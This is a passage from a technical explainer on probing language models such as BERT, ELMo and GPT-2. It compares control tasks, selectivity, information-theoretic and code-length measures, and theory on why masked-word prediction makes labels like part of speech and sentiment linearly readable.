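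They also tried two methods that remove only one direction per tag. Mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with the tag. LEACE is more elaborate and is guaranteed to remove all linear information about the label. The table gives the share of masked words BERT still predicts correctly, compared with 57.0 percent before any removal.

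| Removal method | Broad tags: random / targeted (%) | Detailed tags: random / targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 54.3 / 33.3 | 4.7 / 13.9 |
| Mean projection | 56.9 / 48.6 | 56.7 / 34.2 |
| LEACE | 56.7 / 50.4 | 56.6 / 37.6 |

With the gentler methods, removing the tags always does more damage than the control, which supports the claim that BERT uses part-of-speech information. But the effect of removing the broad tags shrinks from 21 points to between 6 and 8. Much of the 21-point effect probably came from other information that the original method removed along with the tags.

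The new control also has a weakness, because it changes the vectors much less than targeted removal does. Removing 45 random directions out of 768 takes away about 6 percent of a vector's squared length. This leaves a cosine similarity of √0.94, or 0.97, with the original, which matches what Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured. Mean projection on the detailed tags left a similarity of only 0.78, so it removed about 39 percent of the squared length. Some of the damage from targeted removal may therefore come from the size of the change. A fairer control would remove the same share of squared length, using directions unrelated to the tags.

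As another check, the researchers removed the tags, then gave BERT's output layer the correct ones and retrained it. With mean projection and the detailed tags, accuracy rose to 67 percent, above the original 57, so the damaged vectors still contain plenty of other useful information. But this result can't show that only the tags were lost, because the correct tag of a hidden word is a clue that BERT never had.

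There is therefore fairly good evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for named entities still rests on the older method, because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data to repeat that test. Neither study tried to remove sentiment or inference labels.

### Perfect accuracy on a confounded label

Even when BERT or another model uses the information a probe detects, the researcher may have mislabeled that information. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B, a text-generating model with 40 layers, for three kinds of reasoning. They used 250 deductive problems, 250 inductive problems and 250 abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation, and took each kind from a different dataset. At layer 32, a linear probe identified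 the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy on held-out problems.

All the problems in a dataset required the same kind of reasoning, so the probe could have recognised the dataset rather than the reasoning. The datasets differ in topic and vocabulary, and one offers two answers per problem rather than four. When Sahoo and colleagues used linear regression to remove the effects of dataset, number of options and answer length from the vectors, accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance.

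Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains all of the separation, but their test can't establish that. Dataset and reasoning type are the same label in this experiment, so removing one also removes the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had three separate ways of reasoning. They acknowledge that the test may remove real information, and suggest removing only the number of options and the length. They have still shown that the original 100 percent accuracy is not evidence for different kinds of reasoning.

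They also added the difference between two reasoning types to the model's vectors while it worked on problems it had previously got wrong. It then solved 40 percent of them, compared with an average of 31.7 percent when they added random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286. With at most 15 problems, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

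Comparing Qwen3 with an untrained copy would not have shown whether it distinguishes kinds of reasoning. The probe reads only the last token of the prompt, and every prompt ends with the same words, so information about the problem can reach that token only through attention. Pre-training probably makes this information much easier to read, which would produce a large gap. That gap would show only that the trained model distinguishes the datasets better than the untrained copy does. To separate differences in reasoning from other differences between the datasets, a researcher would need problems of all three kinds with the same format and similar vocabulary.

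## How to measure the size of the gap

Most of the gaps so far are differences in percentage points, which can make a result look trivial when both scores are high. For example, Voita and Titov's coreference probes, which decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, reached 92.9 percent accuracy on ELMo's first layer above the embeddings and 90.7 percent on a copy with random layers above the same trained embeddings. The gap is only 2.2 points, but the error rate was 7.1 percent with the trained network and 9.3 percent with the random copy, so training removed about a quarter of the errors.

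A third measure compares the gap with the distance from the majority baseline to a perfect score. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report that in 78.33 percent of this test set the two expressions do not refer to the same thing, so a program that always answers "no" scores 78.3 percent. With t for the trained network's score, r for the random network's and m for the majority baseline, the three measures are

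difference in points = t − r
share of errors removed = (t − r) / (100 − r)
share of the full range = (t − r) / (100 − m).

For coreference they come to 2.2 points, 24 percent and 10 percent. The table adds two pairs of scores from earlier sections.

| Task and network | Trained / random (%) | Majority (%) | Difference (points) | Errors removed (%) | Share of full range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
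| Coreference, ELMo | 92.9 / 90.7 | 78.3 | 2.2 | 24 | 10 |
| Names in CoNLL-2003, BERT | 96.8 / 82.8 | 82.5 | 14.0 | 81 | 80 |
| Word forms, multilingual BERT | 90.4 / 67.0 | 41.0 | 23.4 | 71 | 40 |

Measured in points, the gap is much larger for word forms than for names. On the other two measures, the gap is larger for names, because a probe that labels names can gain at most 17.5 points over the majority baseline.

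A difference in points only works for comparing networks on the same test set. The share of errors removed has a common scale, but it depends heavily on the random network's score. Going from 98 to 99 percent removes half the errors, and so does going from 50 to 75. The share of the full range is the best of the three for comparing tasks, because its denominator depends only on the task. The probes and baselines still have to match. They don't in this table, so the table shows how the order of the tasks can change but doesn't rank them.

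A perfect score may also be impossible. People agree with the official part-of-speech tags about 97 percent of the time, so 97 percent would be a more realistic upper limit for that task than 100.

### Control tasks and selectivity

All three measures use the two accuracies without correcting for how much the probe can memorise, which partly determines each accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks described earlier to measure the probe's ability to memorise separately. They randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each distinct word in the Penn Treebank, with common tags more likely.

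The probe has to memorise these tags, and it can only guess when a word is missing from its training data. The table shows accuracy on both kinds of tag for ELMo's first layer, and selectivity, which is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
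| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and on random tags by 21.6, so accuracy on real tags alone gives no reason to prefer either probe. Limiting the probe's size or its training data made it more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs during training, but it did not consistently make probes more selective.

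The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although it is singular in the treebank. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined two clues, the final "-s" and the word's use in a name, into a category that ELMo may not represent.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tags. The table gives the linear probe's scores, including those on an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's trained embeddings. Two of the figures for random tags are calculated by subtraction.

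| Network under the probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 beats layer 2 by 0.6 points in accuracy but trails it by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 may get its higher accuracy from making words easier to recognise, without representing parts of speech any better.

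The second layer's lead over the untrained network grows from 0.3 points of accuracy to 10.8 points of selectivity. The increase comes from the random tags, where the probe scores 10.5 points lower on layer 2 than on the untrained network. A layer can therefore become more selective just by losing information about which word it represents. Accuracy on the real tags did not fall, so the probe must have used other information to replace the lost word identity. But the higher selectivity doesn't show that layer 2 contains more about parts of speech than layer 1.

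Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising probes for memorising at all, because remembering words is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. They also draw the opposite lesson from the mislabelled company names and recommend an even more accurate probe.

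Another objection is to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests probing a language model with prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, although other experiments there suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt, since the same linear probe scored from 65 to 76 percent on random tags depending on the network it was applied to.

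Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes. Other studies have adapted the control to test for shortcuts a probe could take in their own data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning leads to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so one control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control.

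*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences, and its control probes score at chance, for example between 49.8 and 50.2 percent on a task with two equally common answers. This control is easier to beat than Hewitt and Liang's, because a probe can't learn a rule from shuffled labels that applies to new examples, but it can learn the fixed random tag that Hewitt and Liang give each word.

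### Why training adds no information about the labels

Pimentel and colleagues also raise a more basic problem, which is that BERT cannot know more about a sentence's tags than the sentence itself reveals. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing anything, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. No computation on a message can increase its mutual information with something else, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors can't contain more information about the tags than the words did.

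BERT's vectors also contain no less information than the sentence, provided that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. Someone with unlimited computing power could then work back from the vectors to the sentence. For example, the sentence "love is blind" shows that "love" is a noun, and in principle BERT's vector for "love" does too.

The proof does not depend on how BERT got its weights. Random weights will almost never give two sentences identical vectors, so an untrained BERT also preserves everything. In terms of mutual information, the gap between the two networks is therefore zero. (Layer 0 is an exception if the probe sees one token at a time, because that token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence.)

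A probe still scores better on the trained network because it is not a perfect reader. Its cross-entropy can be written as

cross-entropy = H(T | sentence) + shortfall,

where the shortfall measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The first term is the same for both networks and cancels when we subtract, so the whole gap is the shortfall on the random network minus the shortfall on the trained one. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) treats such a difference as an error, which is small when a probe fits both cases about equally well. In a comparison with an untrained network, it is the quantity of interest, because it measures how much easier training made the tags to extract.

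Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. They tested multilingual BERT and two kinds of vector that ignore context, using the best non-linear probes they could find. The English part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT's vectors reduced this to 0.23 bits, fastText vectors (learned from text, one per word) to 0.39, and vectors learned only from the tagging data to 0.64.

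The same gap can also look small or large depending on what it is compared with. BERT's advantage over fastText is 0.16 bits, which is 4.4 percent of the original uncertainty but 41 percent of the uncertainty that fastText left. For Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText only 0.23, although BERT's true mutual information could not be lower than fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data. Even their strongest probes therefore partly measured how easily information could be extracted.

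A follow-up, *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), accounts for limited data by defining its measure as what a learner can extract from a given number of examples. It proves that processing the input can increase this quantity.

### Information that a linear probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader instead of the data. In their example, an encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the original text, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds usable information but no information in the older sense.

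To define it, choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. For labels Y and inputs X, let

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any predictor in V can achieve from X.

Usable information is then the improvement over a predictor that sees no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only linear probes, it is the amount by which the best linear probe lowers the cross-entropy.

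The open and closed shop example from the discussion of inference is an extreme case if "open" is +1, "closed" is −1 and all four pairs are equally common. The two numbers determine whether the sentences match, so their mutual information with the label is 1 bit. But the best linear probe sets its weights to zero and gives each label a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. (Another linear probe could get three pairs right, but the penalty for its confident mistake on the fourth would outweigh the gain from the other three.) If a layer multiplies the two numbers, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although the layer adds no information about the sentences.

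Measured in cross-entropy, the gap is the usable information that pre-training added for one family of probes. A different family can give a different, equally valid gap, so a gap measured with linear probes applies only to linear probes. *Data Checklist* (2024) uses usable information to describe how easy a dataset is for a family of models. To compare tasks with different labels, we can divide the gap by H_V(Y | no input), its maximum possible value.

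### What a layer adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score is misleading when the baseline and the layer contain different information. For example, a layer might represent the part of speech only of words whose usual tag is wrong in the sentence, like "Met" in "The Met is closing soon". A probe on that layer would score far below one on plain word vectors, because most words have their usual tag. The difference would be negative, even though the layer contains part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack.

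Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline's vector B followed by zeros, and the other reads B followed by the layer's vector R:

conditional score = score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0].

The score measures only the information that the layer adds to the baseline B, so information that B has and the layer lacks doesn't lower it. The table shows the results for linear probes on ELMo in bits of usable information, with the embeddings as the baseline.

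| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning on the embeddings removes half of layer 1's advantage over layer 2, because most of the information layer 2 had lost is also in the embeddings. The same happened in RoBERTa. Measured by subtraction, part-of-speech information declines in the later layers, but conditional scores show that the part that comes from context lasts much deeper into the network. For entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern. In theory a conditional score can't be lower than a subtracted one, so the drop from 0.18 to 0.17 bits for sentiment suggests that differences of about 0.01 bits are noise.

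Hewitt and colleagues used trained embeddings as their baseline, but their method would also work with an untrained BERT. A gap of 20 points between the trained and untrained networks can combine a gain of 25 from context with a loss of 5 as information about word identity fades. A probe given both networks' vectors together would come closer to measuring the 25-point gain.

### Code length

Voita and Titov measure how quickly a probe learns as well as how well it finally performs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In their online code, she sends the labels in blocks.

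OntoNotes has about 2.07 million training words, each tagged with one of 48 part-of-speech labels. Alice and Bob have no trained probe at first, so Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels at log₂ 48 = 5.6 bits each, or about 11,600 bits in total. She and Bob then each train the same probe on that block. The probe gives a probability p to the correct label of each word in the next block, and sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits.

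They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks that roughly double in size, until a probe trained on half of the data encodes the other half. For n labels of K kinds, of which the first block contains t₁, the total is

code length = t₁ log₂ K − (sum of log₂ p over all later labels).

Alice doesn't have to send the probe, because Bob can train an identical one. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe learns it early and most of the labels take few bits to send. The early blocks take many bits if the probe has to memorise the labels word by word.

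Code length can separate real labels from random ones when accuracy does not. At ELMo's layer 0, a probe with two hidden layers predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the random tags was 302 kilobits long, compared with 173 for the real tags. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but their code was longer in all ten.

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that had random layers above the trained embeddings. The accuracies were similar, but the code lengths clearly differed. The table gives their layer 1 results and two derived columns.

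| Task | Accuracy, trained / random (%) | Errors removed (%) | Code, trained / random (kilobits) | Code shortened by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 49 | 192 / 294 | 35 |
| Phrase types | 86.4 / 77.6 | 39 | 570 / 1,081 | 47 |
| Entity types | 95.0 / 93.5 | 23 | 27 / 35 | 23 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 24 | 51 / 65 | 22 |

Much of the contrast between accuracy and code length comes from comparing a difference in points with a ratio. For part of speech, the 2.1-point difference in accuracy equals half of the random network's errors, while the code is a third shorter. For entities and coreference, the share of errors removed is almost the same as the share of code length saved, and in the study's other three tasks the two shares differ by only 6 to 8 points. The main advantage of code length is therefore its stability. When the researchers changed only the probe's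 random starting point, the ranking of ELMo's two upper layers changed under accuracy but not under code length.

The size of the gap also depends on how code length is reported. Voita and Titov say that random layers gain at most half as much from context as trained ones, which is true of the compression ratio but not of the code length in kilobits. The compression ratio is the length of a code that treats all labels as equally likely, divided by the actual length. For part-of-speech tags, it rises from 24.5 at layer 0 to 38.5 with random layers and 58.8 with trained ones, so random layers provide 41 percent of the gain. The code length falls from 462 kilobits to 294 with random layers and 192 with trained ones, so random layers provide 62 percent of the saving.

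*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) applied the online code to BERT-base, but not to an untrained copy. It reports compression ratios to remove the effect of dataset size. In BERT's best layer, the ratio was 16.87 for entity types and 4.58 for coreference. This doesn't mean that BERT encodes entities almost four times as well, because coreference has only two labels, so even the uncompressed code uses just 1 bit per item. Dividing the labels' actual entropy by the code length would at least account for how common each label is.

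### Whether biased test sets explain the close accuracies

Ray Choudhury and Kalra think trained and untrained networks score close together because the test sets reward memorization, so code length solves a problem that lies in the data. Their coreference results support this view. After they balanced the two labels, a probe with a hidden layer scored 85.9 percent on BERT and 73.1 percent on random BERT. The gap was almost 13 points, compared with 2.2 in Voita and Titov's unbalanced test. The two studies used different networks, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

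The test set can't explain why Ray Choudhury and Kalra found a much larger part-of-speech gap than Voita and Titov, because both studies used the same OntoNotes test set. Before any filtering, the derived scores for Ray Choudhury and Kalra's larger probe are 97.3 percent on BERT and 79.9 percent on random BERT, a gap of about 17 points. Voita and Titov's gap is 2.1 points. A more likely cause is that Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings, which already place similar words together, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra made every weight random. The two studies also used different probes.

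They also have a mathematical objection. For a simple probe with k weights and n examples, a standard approximation gives

code length ≈ −log₂ p(all labels | best weights) + (k/2) log₂ n.

The second term, the number of bits needed to describe the probe, is the same whichever network the vectors come from, so Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that code length is inherently better than an ordinary probe. But the first term still depends on the vectors, and the approximation seems to fail here. A linear probe for 48 labels on ELMo's 1,024-number vectors has 49,200 weights, so with 2.07 million examples the second term alone would be about 516,000 bits. That is more than twice the total code length that Voita and Titov obtained with a larger probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that they don't mean their claim as a general criticism of information-theoretic probes.

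### Structure or neighbouring words

A large gap on any of these measures doesn't show what information the probe uses. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that it may use only information about the neighbouring words. They trained a small non-linear probe to predict a token's neighbours from that token's BERT vector alone. The probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3 percent of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2 percent of the time at layer 2. Its best score for words two steps away was 24.2 percent. Scores for all neighbours were between 6 and 12 percent at layer 0.

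A probe could therefore tag "Met" as a noun because its vector contains information about "The" and "is", and learn the grammatical rule from its own training labels. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that no existing baseline can reject it. Random word vectors and control tasks test only for memorisation. Embeddings without context lack the neighbouring words, so beating them does not prove that a network encodes structure. Random layers mix in the neighbours, which makes them the strongest baseline, but a trained network might store the same neighbours in a form that the probe can use more easily.

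Limiting the probe's training data doesn't solve the measurement problem either. When Kunz and Kuhlmann probed for the type of relation between two words, layer 0 did better than layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples, and layer 6 did better only with more. If BERT had stored grammatical relations directly, a probe with little training data should have benefited most from them. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the probe first learns easy cases, such as that "the" is a determiner, and that layer 0 makes individual words easier to recognise.

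The number of dimensions also affected the result. ELMo's embeddings have half as many dimensions as its upper layers. Joining each embedding to a copy of itself added no information, but it put the embeddings ahead of layer 1 until the training set reached about 2,000 examples. Conditional probing could have a similar problem, since one of its probes receives twice as many informative numbers as the other.

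Some evidence counts against the context-only hypothesis for part-of-speech tags. Immediate neighbours are easiest to recover at layers 2 and 3, while a linear probe in Liu and colleagues' experiments tagged words best at layers 6 to 8. But the improvement over layer 2 is only about 1.5 points, and words further away may account for it. A more direct test would give a linear probe the trained embeddings of a word and its neighbours, without any of BERT's layers. If it tagged as well as a probe on BERT, the neighbours would be enough to explain BERT's result.

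Kunz and Kuhlmann don't dispute that the gap exists. They accept that probes can show how easy a task is to learn from a set of vectors, and Pimentel and colleagues' argument leads to the same conclusion. They object to the further claim that BERT contains a grammar like the annotators'.

Researchers still disagree about how to separate what a model knows from what a probe learns. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training language models further with random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. The paper also shows that a single accuracy score can mislead. Two versions of OLMo, taken from different points in its training, both solved 3.5 percent of a set of arithmetic problems. After both were trained further in the same way, with rewards for correct answers, the best run reached 8.5 percent for one version and 55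 percent for the other.

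## Why predicting missing words makes unseen labels readable

BERT's pre-training text has no labels such as "negative" or "verb", but the right guess for a missing word often depends on them. After "The jokes fall flat and the plot never starts", the sentence "It was ___" is more likely to end in "terrible" than in "great". A network can get these probabilities right only if it has some information about the review's sentiment, and BERT computes them in a way that lets a linear probe read that information.

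### From word scores to log-odds

BERT predicts a hidden word from the last layer's vector at that position, h. The output layer turns h into another vector of 768 numbers, z, and gives each word w in the vocabulary the score

score(w) = e_w · z + c_w,

where e_w is a vector for the word and c_w is a single number. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the same total, so the total cancels when we compare two words:

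log [p(great) / p(terrible)] = (e_great − e_terrible) · z + c_great − c_terrible.

The left side is the log-odds of "great" against "terrible". The right side is a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus an offset, which is what a linear probe computes. If BERT gives "great" a probability of 1 percent and "terrible" 6 percent, the log-odds are log(1/6), about −1.8. A probe with the weights e_great − e_terrible and the same offset would also produce −1.8 and label the review negative.

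The equation also holds for an untrained BERT, which uses the same formula. But its probabilities are unrelated to what people write, so its log-odds don't follow the sentiment of the text. On this account, pre-training contributes to the gap by making the log-odds follow the label.

The argument is exact only for z. *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* describes the output layer as a classifier with one hidden layer, so a small non-linear step lies between h and z. Probes usually take h or a layer below it as input. They may do nearly as well on those layers, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that they will.

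### Vectors of visible words

The argument so far covers only masked words, but token probes also read the vectors of visible ones. The tokens that BERT's training selects for prediction but leaves visible help extend the argument to these vectors. Half of those tokens are the original word, and half are random replacements from a vocabulary of about 30,000.

Let p(w) be the probability of word w given only its context. If the visible word is v, Bayes' rule gives

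P(v is the original) ≈ p(v) / (p(v) + 1/30,000).

The log-odds between any two words other than v are the same as if v had been masked, because a random replacement is equally likely to be v whichever word it replaced. In "The Met is closing soon", an ideal vector for "Met" would therefore encode both the word itself and a ranking of alternatives, such as "museum" and "shop", by how well they fit the context. A probe could use this ranking to label "Met" as a noun here.

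But training only weakly rewards learning this ranking. If the context gives the visible word a probability of 1 percent, all the alternatives together get only about 0.3 percent, so errors in their order barely affect the training loss.

### Why the last layer need not be best

A label such as "noun" covers thousands of words, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The log-odds of any two words are a linear function of z, but the log of a sum is not. For example, suppose z is a single number and the vocabulary has three words. "Dog" scores z, "Tuesday" scores −z and "ran" always scores 2.

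| z | p(dog) (%) | p(Tuesday) (%) | p(ran) (%) | More likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0 | 5 | noun |
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 79 | verb |
| −5 | 0 | 95 | 5 | noun |

A linear probe can only split the values of z at one point, so it can't separate the middle values from those at both ends. With 768 numbers, training could give all nouns a shared direction that a probe can use. The model can predict well without such a direction, because its output layer only has to distinguish individual words.

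This is one reason why a layer specialised in choosing words may be worse for part-of-speech tags than an earlier one, as in the probes on BERT's separate layers. Another reason is that the last layer moves away from the input word, which is good evidence for a tag. When the researchers gave BERT the sentence "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", applying the output layer to layer 9 recovered it exactly, but applying it to layer 12 gave "sad" in place of "bitter".

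### Classification as sentence completion

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of the argument for models that predict the next word. They call a task natural if a linear classifier can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. To tell positive film reviews from negative ones, for example, the classifier could subtract the probability that ":(" comes next from the probability that ":)" does.

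More precisely, a task is (τ, B)-natural if some classifier with no weight larger than B in size has an average loss of at most τ. If a model's cross-entropy is within ε of the lowest possible value, a linear classifier on the model's predicted probabilities can achieve a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε / γ).

The number γ measures how well the model's training text covers the task. If film reviews make up a thousandth of that text and the task uses the same kind of reviews, γ is 0.001. B depends on how likely the informative words are. After a review, an informative continuation such as ":)" is far less likely than "The", so the classifier needs large weights to turn small probabilities into a clear decision. Adding the prompt "This movie is" makes words such as "good" and "boring" more likely, so B can be smaller.

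The bound is too loose to predict a probe's accuracy. Even with τ = 0, B = 1 and γ = 0.001, the model would have to be within 0.0005 nats per word of perfect prediction to guarantee a loss below 1. Under the hinge loss, which the theorem covers, a classifier that always outputs zero already has a loss of 1. The bound is loose because it allows for all the model's errors to fall on film reviews. It still supports the general claim that better word prediction should make such tasks easier.

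The theorem is also about predicted probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, while a probe takes the much shorter hidden vector as input. To connect the two, Saunshi and colleagues average the word vectors, weighting each by its predicted probability. If the log of the softmax denominator is a quadratic function of the hidden vector, this average is a linear function of the hidden vector, and the guarantee also applies to a probe on the hidden vector. In GPT-2 the linear relation is only approximate. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the best linear fit leaves 28 percent of the average's squared size unexplained.

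They also trained linear classifiers on GPT-2's outputs for the same dataset.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy (%) | With a prompt added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | 87.5 | 89.4 |
| Probability-weighted average of word vectors | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per label | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Random projection of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 |

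A probe that uses only the probabilities of at most four words gets about three-quarters of the improvement over guessing that a probe on the hidden vector gets. This is good evidence that word prediction and sentiment are linked in the way the theorem assumes. But the hidden vector does better than any set of probabilities in the table, so its probe also uses information that sentence completion doesn't explain. Some of that information may be which words appear in the review, which an untrained network would preserve too. Saunshi and colleagues leave guarantees for BERT to future work.

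### When the label explains the missing word

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, divide each example into a visible part and a hidden part. Their simplest theorem assumes that the two parts are independent once the label is known. Suppose the hidden word is "great" in 30 percent of positive reviews and 5 percent of negative ones. If the rest of the review affects the hidden word only through the label, the best prediction is

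p(great | visible text) = 0.05 + 0.25 × p(positive | visible text).

A prediction of 17.5 percent for "great" then means that the review is equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability of the label is a linear function of the predicted probability of "great", no matter how complicated the relation between the text and its sentiment is.

The average hidden parts for the k labels must be linearly independent. Otherwise, two different mixtures of labels could give the same prediction, and no probe could tell them apart. If both conditions hold and the model predicts perfectly, the number of labelled examples a probe needs grows with k rather than with the complexity of the text. This fits the finding that gaps between pre-trained and untrained networks can widen when probes have little training data.

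The independence assumption is false for real text. In "The soup was cold and the waiter was ___", the word "waiter" favours "rude" over "dull" even if we know the review is negative. Lee, Lei and colleagues relax the assumption by adding hidden variables, such as the topic, and allowing some dependence to remain. Their bound on the probe's error grows with the remaining dependence and with the model's prediction error. They also use squared error where BERT uses cross-entropy, but the same word probabilities minimise both.

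Wei, Xie and Ma (2021), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, analyse masked language modelling directly. They assume that a hidden Markov model generates the text, which means that a chain of unseen states runs through the sentence and each state produces one word. The states could be parts of speech. The ideal prediction for a masked word is again a weighted average, this time of the word probabilities in each state:

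p(word | context) = Σ p(word | state) × p(state | context).

The theorem concerns labels that a linear classifier could assign from the probabilities of the chain's starting state. If the states' word distributions are linearly independent, a linear map can recover these state probabilities from the network's word probabilities, so a linear classifier on the word probabilities can assign the same labels. The theorem also assumes that the network's probabilities are exact, that the chain can start in any state, and that it keeps mixing among its states.

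Linear independence is impossible if there are more states than words in the vocabulary, and Wei and colleagues expect realistic models of language to need more states than words. They trained small BERT-like networks on artificial languages with 10 words and between 4 and 30 states. Adding a trained prompt to the input improved the classifier in every case, especially when there were more states than words.

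Their other model adds a memory that stays fixed through the sentence. In "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily", the memory could hold the subject, the place and the sentiment, while the changing state determines the part of speech. A word such as "the" reveals almost nothing about sentiment, so it helps that recovering sentiment no longer requires every state to be informative. But the classifier in this theorem uses attention to select informative positions, so the theorem doesn't cover a linear probe on the average of all the token vectors.

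### Theory from 2025 and 2026

These theorems mostly describe predicted probabilities. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, instead derive a formula for the hidden vector in a next-word model:

hidden vector ≈ A × [log p(concepts | text)] + b.

The brackets hold one number for every possible combination of concepts, such as "sports, past tense, favourable". The derivation assumes perfect prediction, a sufficiently varied vocabulary, and text that almost completely determines the concepts behind it. It also assumes a limit on how much the likely concepts can change from one output word to another.

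The formula gives the vector from the concepts, but a probe has to recover the concepts from the vector. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so no linear map can recover the probability of every combination from 768 numbers. A probe has the easier task of recovering one concept at a time, but the formula alone doesn't guarantee that this is possible.

Cai and Shi (2026) show in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* that masked training can fail to teach a network how common each kind of text is in its corpus. Suppose a corpus is half computer code and half prose, but the network behaves as if 80 percent were code. Its log-odds for code against prose are then too high by log 4, or about 1.4, in every context. If the visible words already favour code by 1,000 to 1, this error raises the probability of code only from 99.90 to 99.98 percent and hardly affects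 the loss. Cai and Shi prove that when training always leaves enough words visible to identify the kind of text, the penalty for such errors shrinks exponentially with the number of visible words.

BERT may learn overall proportions badly because its training leaves most words visible. This should matter little to a linear probe, because the probe's offset can correct a constant error in the log-odds. The theory also assumes that all of a network's predictions come from one consistent probability distribution over texts, but BERT's may not.

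### What the argument predicts for the four labels

A cloze prompt is a text with a blank whose likely fillers reveal a label. The name comes from a 1953 test in which people guessed words missing from a passage. The table gives a possible prompt for each of the four tasks.

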